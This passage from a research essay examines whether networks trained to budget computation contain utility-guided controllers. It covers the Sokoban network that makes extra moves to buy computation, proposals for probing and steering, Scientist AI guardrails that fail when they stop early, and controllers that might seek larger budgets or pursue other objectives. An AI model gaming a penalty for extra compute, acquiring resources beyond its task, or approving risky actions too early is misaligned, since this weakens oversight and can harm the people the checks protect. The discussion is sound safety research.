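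In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described a similar network they had trained, with only 1.29 million parameters. It often walked in circles before starting to push boxes, especially in complicated positions. Each move gives the network another round of computation but carries a small penalty. When the researchers let it compute at the start without moving, it walked in circles less. The network has no halting unit or separate action for thinking, so it had apparently learned to make extra moves to get more computation, despite the penalty.

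Later work found plans inside such networks. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes on the network's activations to read the directions in which it would push boxes from each square, and they could change how it played by altering those activations. Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out part of the mechanism. The network builds paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When several paths conflict, the strength of the activations along each one acts much like a value and determines which path survives.

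This is good evidence that training can produce a comparison of options without anyone designing one. But the options are ways of moving boxes, whereas explicit metareasoning requires a comparison between computing further and acting now. The network could move in circles because no path is yet strong enough to determine its next move. A rule based on one cue, such as "keep moving harmlessly until a plan is complete", would produce the same behavior. To show explicit metareasoning, researchers would have to find a signal for how much another round of computation would improve the plan, then show that the network compares it with the penalty for a move.

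### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies has met the standard set out at the start. Several have found signals for difficulty, length, progress or success, and some have shown that changing a related direction changes when a model stops. Nobody has isolated a signal inside a reasoning model for the gain from further computation, or shown that a model weighs such a signal against the extra tokens required.

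An experiment that could do so would start with the training proposed earlier, on many combinations of price and stake, with both stated in the prompt. Researchers would then measure the actual gain from further reasoning at many points in the model's traces. At each point, they would force an answer many times to measure current accuracy, let the model continue many times for several lengths, and force answers again. Bulut made a similar measurement with four continuations from each point, but this experiment would need far more. Even with 100 answers before and 100 after, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07 when accuracy is near one half, which is larger than many of the gains that matter.

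The central test would compare pairs of points with the same difficulty, current accuracy, position in the trace and expected remaining length. Further reasoning might raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.70 at one point but only to 0.42 at the other. Such differences are likely to exist. When Bulut raised the budget for fresh attempts from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, one small model went from solving 0% of harder problems to solving 79%, while another stayed between 10% and 12%.

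Changing the price would then separate a gain estimate from a finished preference. If the model budgets well, the signals should behave as follows.

| Signal | Larger gain, same difficulty and accuracy | Higher price, same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty cue | No change | No change |
| Estimate of the gain | Rises | No change |
| Preference for continuing | Rises | Falls |

Steering would show whether the model uses the estimate. Suppose the next 200 tokens would raise accuracy by 0.05, and researchers shift the signal so that it indicates 0.10. With a stake of 1, the price at which the model switches to stopping should rise from 0.00025 to 0.0005 per token. With a stake of 2, it should rise twice as much, from 0.0005 to 0.001. The effect of a vector that merely made the closing marker less likely would not be expected to double with the stake. Researchers could also test random vectors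 of the same size, and could pair the activations from one trace with the gains measured in another to reveal correlations due to drift.

Positive results on all of these tests would be strong evidence for explicit metareasoning. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. For GPT-OSS at high effort, for example, Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probe predicted whether the model's most common answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.76. The case for an amortized policy would be strongest if the model chose well at new combinations of price and stake and even nonlinear probes found no separate estimate of the gain.

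## Whether learned budgeting implies a utility-guided controller

The worry that efficient budgeting puts a goal-directed part inside a network rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A network that budgets well chooses as if it maximized accuracy minus the cost of computation.
2. Any network that chooses this way must represent the values of its options and compare them.
3. A component that makes this comparison at run time is a utility-guided controller.
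4. Such a controller brings the kind of goal-directedness that worries safety researchers.

If all four claims are true, developers who train a system to save tokens also give it something like a small agent. But the argument uses "utility" in several senses, and something can be a utility in one sense without being one in the others.

### Four places where a utility can be

In the 200-token example, the utility is 1 for a right answer minus λ for each token. The developers' training program may use this formula to score the network, and an observer may use it to describe the network's choices. The network's activations may contain quantities from the formula, such as the expected gain of 0.05. Part of the network may also compare those quantities and use the result to determine whether to continue.

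| Where the utility is | Evidence that would show it | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The developers' code | Nowhere |
| Observer's description | The network's choices | Choosing as if by utility |
| Activations | Probes that separate value from difficulty and preference | Representing values |
| Run-time comparison | Steering that changes choices as the formula predicts | Comparing values and being a controller |

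Heckerman and colleagues' treatment table has a utility in only two of these places, the designers' calculations and an observer's description of the program. A network's activations can also contain useful information that the network doesn't use to choose. Lugoloobi and colleagues extracted predictions of success from several models, but the researchers' own router made the comparison.

### Choosing as if by utility

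Almost by definition, a good budgeter chooses as if it maximized accuracy minus a penalty for computation, so we can infer very little about the network from this premise. Decision theorists have proved that any agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if it maximized some expected utility. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that an observer may be able to assign a utility and a set of beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. If every outcome has the same utility, for example, a random choice is as good as any other.

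The description also doesn't determine the penalty per token. Suppose a network continues when 200 more tokens would gain 0.05 and stops when they would gain 0.02. Its choices are consistent with any penalty between 0.0001 and 0.00025 per token. An observer might choose 0.0002, but nothing inside the network has to correspond to that number.

Current models often budget too badly for the premise to apply. On Fan and colleagues' exams, they mostly worked in the printed order, regardless of what each question was worth. Describing them as maximizing a utility that gives more weight to early questions would only restate the order in which they worked.

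### What training leaves behind

The premise that a good budgeter must represent and compare values resembles the idea, in the study of animal learning, that brains store the values of actions. Some critics of that idea have proposed policy-gradient methods as a model of behaviour without values. A value-based method learns how much reward to expect from each action and uses those estimates to choose, while a policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy-gradient methods can act without stored values but still need values to learn.

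A basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE shows why. After each attempt, it changes the policy's parameters by

step size × return × gradient of the log-probability of the choice made

where the return is the total reward from that choice onwards. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of continuing and the policy starts by continuing half the time. The gradient is then 0.5 after continuing and −0.5 after stopping. In the 200-token example, the average return is 0.63 for continuing at the lower price and 0.60 for stopping. Each choice occurs half the time, so the average change is

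0.5 × 0.5 × 0.63 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.0075

times the step size, and the network becomes more likely to continue. At the higher price, the return for continuing is 0.59, the average change is −0.0025, and the network becomes more likely to stop.

The return has to include later rewards. The immediate reward for continuing is −0.02, the penalty for using tokens, while the immediate reward for stopping averages 0.60. A method that used only immediate rewards would therefore teach the network to always stop. Fox and Loewenstein note that this approach works only in special cases, such as problems where each choice brings its whole reward at once.

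Each return is a rough estimate of the value of a choice. Fox and Loewenstein call these estimates "volatile" because the method uses them for an update and doesn't keep them for the policy to use when selecting actions. They say values are needed because both kinds of method aim to maximize total expected reward.

Fox and Loewenstein count the learning algorithm as part of the agent. This makes sense for an animal, which keeps learning while it acts. But when developers release a network with fixed weights, the program that calculated the returns is no longer running, and only the policy remains. Fox and Loewenstein's argument therefore shows that there was a utility in the training objective, but not that the finished network contains one.

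Some systems may still represent or calculate value after release. Developers often train a critic, a second component that predicts the return. If the critic and the policy share layers, training pushes the shared activations to carry information about value, and some of it may remain after the developers remove the critic's output. He and Tang's controller had no critic, so this could not have happened to it. A system that keeps learning after release also keeps calculating returns, so its training utility continues to shape its behaviour while people use it.

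### Information in a policy and the form it takes

One could reply that a policy that chooses well must contain the values in some form. Richens and colleagues prove a result like this about world models, which predict how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its probabilities don't change. Anyone who can give the agent new goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

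√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.10 with 51 sub-goals and 0.05 with 201.

The estimates come from either-or goals. Suppose the agent must commit to one of two outcomes, either that an action will succeed at most *k* times in 50 tries or that it will succeed more often. A good agent picks the more likely outcome, so the value of *k* at which it switches shows how often the action succeeds. An observer could similarly find the gain from further reasoning by raising the penalty on computation until a good budgeter stops.

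Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model had a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

They conclude that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. But they say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

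The same is true of the lookup table of continuation probabilities described earlier, from which an observer can calculate values that the program never uses.

How much an observer can recover depends on how much the agent can do. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent must achieve goals only on its next step, even a perfect policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Similarly, a budgeting policy for one fixed computation penalty reveals only whether each gain is larger or smaller than that penalty.

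*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information a policy that is optimal for a single reward contains about its environment. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* policies that assign one action to each state. The paper proves that if all environments are equally likely beforehand, each of these policies is best in an equal share of them. The proof swaps the effects of actions, which turns any environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/*mⁿ* of the original space, which gives *n* log₂ *m* bits of information.

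With 20 states and 2 actions, that is 20 bits. Writing the policy as a list of yes-or-no choices takes exactly that many, so the list contains all the information the theorem requires. Those 20 bits leave most of the environment unknown, since an environment of this size has 760 independent transition probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model would take. Their theorem also doesn't apply directly to budgeting, because it assumes that the reward depends only on states and that the actions are interchangeable beforehand. In budgeting, continuing uses tokens and stopping ends the trace, so the two actions are not interchangeable.

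These theorems don't show that a good budgeter must compare values, and the agent in Wald's test budgets well by only counting heads and tails. It is more plausible that training with many different stakes and penalties for computation makes comparing values the easiest method to learn. The earlier compactness argument supports this, and *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the same argument about varied tasks in general. If the argument is right, some networks probably compare values, but researchers have not yet found a comparison between further computation and its penalty inside a reasoning model.

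### When a comparison makes a controller

The premise that a run-time comparison makes a component a utility-guided controller is true by definition if the component compares expected utilities. If comparing any scores were enough, every language model would qualify, including those that never learned to budget, because a language model scores every possible next token and is more likely to write tokens with higher scores. At some point in a trace, for example, the closing marker might score 2.1 and "Wait" 1.8. Such scores should count only if they estimate the expected utility of each option, in which case they should change accordingly when the network knows that the price or stake has changed.

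BMPS is a utility-guided controller, and so is the router from Lugoloobi and colleagues. The router does little more than subtract a cost from each option's predicted chance of success and pick the option with the highest result. It's hard to see anything dangerous in that, so being a utility-guided controller can't be enough to make a component a safety concern.

A system can also have goals without such a controller. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. For example, a chess-playing AI prefers winning to losing. The paper distinguishes programs that search through possible moves from networks that propose a move instantly, but treats both as ways for an agent to pursue its goals. A chess network that had compiled all its choices during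 training would still play to win, so showing that a network makes no comparisons doesn't show that it has no goals.

### The scope of a budgeting utility

The danger depends largely on what the utility covers. A budgeting utility could cover only tokens and correctness on the current question, or it could also cover states of the world, such as what the user does next. Suppose a model can give two correct answers of equal length, one of which would lead the user to buy a product. A utility over only tokens and correctness scores both answers the same, while one that also includes sales scores them differently.

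A budgeting controller gives little reason for worry. It can only continue or stop computing, and nothing that happens after the answer affects its utility, so it would gain nothing by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangers they describe require a system to combine intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world). The controller has few affordances and only a very narrow goal.

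The worry is that this scope could widen. A controller that takes stakes into account needs a number for how much a right answer is worth. If the developers supply that number, the controller doesn't have to model the world. If the network has to estimate it, the network must predict what people will do with the answer. A mistake about a drug dose could harm a patient, for example, so the network would have to assign that question a higher stake than a trivia question.

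When questions share a budget, the computation spent on one affects how much is left for later ones. In the earlier example with two questions, a thousand tokens left over from question 1 could add 0.25 points on question 2, so unused tokens have value. Over a long task, a controller could do better by getting a larger budget, perhaps by requesting one or by running work on another machine, though a controller that can only continue or stop could do neither. This would be a small example of what safety researchers have long argued, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources.

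A network might also reuse the mechanism it learned for budgeting to make other choices. *Institutional AI* warns that an optimizer that develops inside a network may pursue a different objective from the one used in training, so safety measures designed around the training objective may not cover it. None of the studies of budgeting networks discussed so far has found this.

The relaxed view is convincing for a model that answers one question at a time under a compute penalty its developers set. It becomes less convincing as models estimate the stakes themselves, manage budgets over long tasks and gain access to tools. Most of the added risk would come from these wider responsibilities and would exist even if the budgeting policy were fully amortized.

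### What Scientist AI would need

Scientist AI is a proposal for a powerful system that doesn't pursue goals and has few ways to act on the world. In the 2025 version, a world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine averages over them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system learns from a fixed dataset and keeps no memory between questions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as a bet that developers can turn growing capability into better explanations and predictions instead of open-ended agency.

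Bengio and colleagues' design already relies on amortization. Averaging over every theory would take far too long, so they would train a neural network to approximate the result, which moves most of the computation into training. They also propose extra deliberation at run time, because a network's immediate answers can be incoherent and easy to manipulate. During this deliberation, the network would look for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty about the answer.

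Designers could train the system as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which produces outputs with probabilities proportional to their rewards. If three explanations had rewards of 3, 2 and 1, a GFlowNet would produce them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, whereas a reward maximizer would always produce the first. The system would still need to decide how long to deliberate, and its designers could train it to do that too.

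Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put any agency the system needs into a scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable code that calls a network named the Predictor and controls how its output is used. Designers could use the scaffold for budgeting as well. If good budgeting turned out to require explicit metareasoning, the scaffold could estimate how much another round of explanation would improve the answer, subtract a penalty for the extra tokens, and continue if the result was positive. The system would then contain a utility-guided controller, but anyone could read its utility in the code and check that it covered only tokens and accuracy. A controller that developed inside the Predictor during training would be harder to check, because researchers would have to infer its utility from activations and behaviour.

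If an amortized policy is enough, training a system to be efficient doesn't require it to compare values. A particular network may still compare them, because training can produce such comparisons even where a simpler policy would do, or for reasons unrelated to budgeting. The policy may also favor some outcomes in the world over others, depending on what training rewarded.

The 2026 proposal places strict limits on that reward. Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. A reward for correct answers to a fixed set of questions, minus a penalty per token, seems to meet this requirement, but a reward for whether users return the next day does not. Either reward could produce an amortized policy for when to stop, but the second could teach a model to stop as soon as it had an answer users would like, even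 if the answer was wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Under their assumptions, this chance is at most

C × R

Among the Predictors that could exist before training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group with similar training loss. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The reason given for expecting both numbers to be small is that serious and sustained harm would require many coordinated errors, which training would not reward.

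The bound applies whether the errors come from an optimizer inside the network or from ordinary inaccuracy. Evidence that the Predictor's budgeting was amortized would therefore not be enough to show that the bound's assumptions hold. Designers would still have to show that rewarding efficiency did not make dangerous Predictors much more likely.

### Unsafe budgeting without a comparison

A budgeting policy can cause harm without comparing values or having any goal beyond the present question. Scientist AI has been proposed as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if it estimates that the probability of harm is too high. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and full deliberation would put the probability of harm at 0.10, so the guardrail should block the action. Earlier estimates are noisy, and at each of five checks the estimate has an independent 20% chance of falling below 0.05. If the guardrail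 saves computation by approving the action at the first such estimate, it will approve the action with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

This rule has a threshold but no utility. It would be less of a problem if the estimates were exact Bayesian probabilities, which stay calibrated no matter when the guardrail stops. But a network's estimates contain errors, and the rule tends to stop when an error makes an action look safe.

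The 2025 proposal suggests a partial remedy of being more cautious when limited computation leaves an estimate uncertain. If a short deliberation gives a probability of 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.04, the true figure could be as high as 0.07, so the guardrail should block the action or keep computing. This works only if the margin is accurate, and a policy that stops early may also underestimate its uncertainty.

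The 2026 bound also doesn't cover harm from stopping too soon, because Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system, which could catch some of these mistakes.

In some cases, explicit metareasoning would be the safer design. Suppose another 200 tokens would raise the guardrail's chance of correctly judging an action by 0.001, and each token carries a penalty of 0.0003, for a total of 0.06. With a stake of 1, the gain is worth 0.001, so the guardrail should stop. If the action could do serious damage and the stake is 100, the gain is worth 0.10, so the guardrail should continue. A policy trained only on cases with a stake of 1 would stop both times, while a controller that received the new stake and estimated the gain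 correctly would keep checking the dangerous action.
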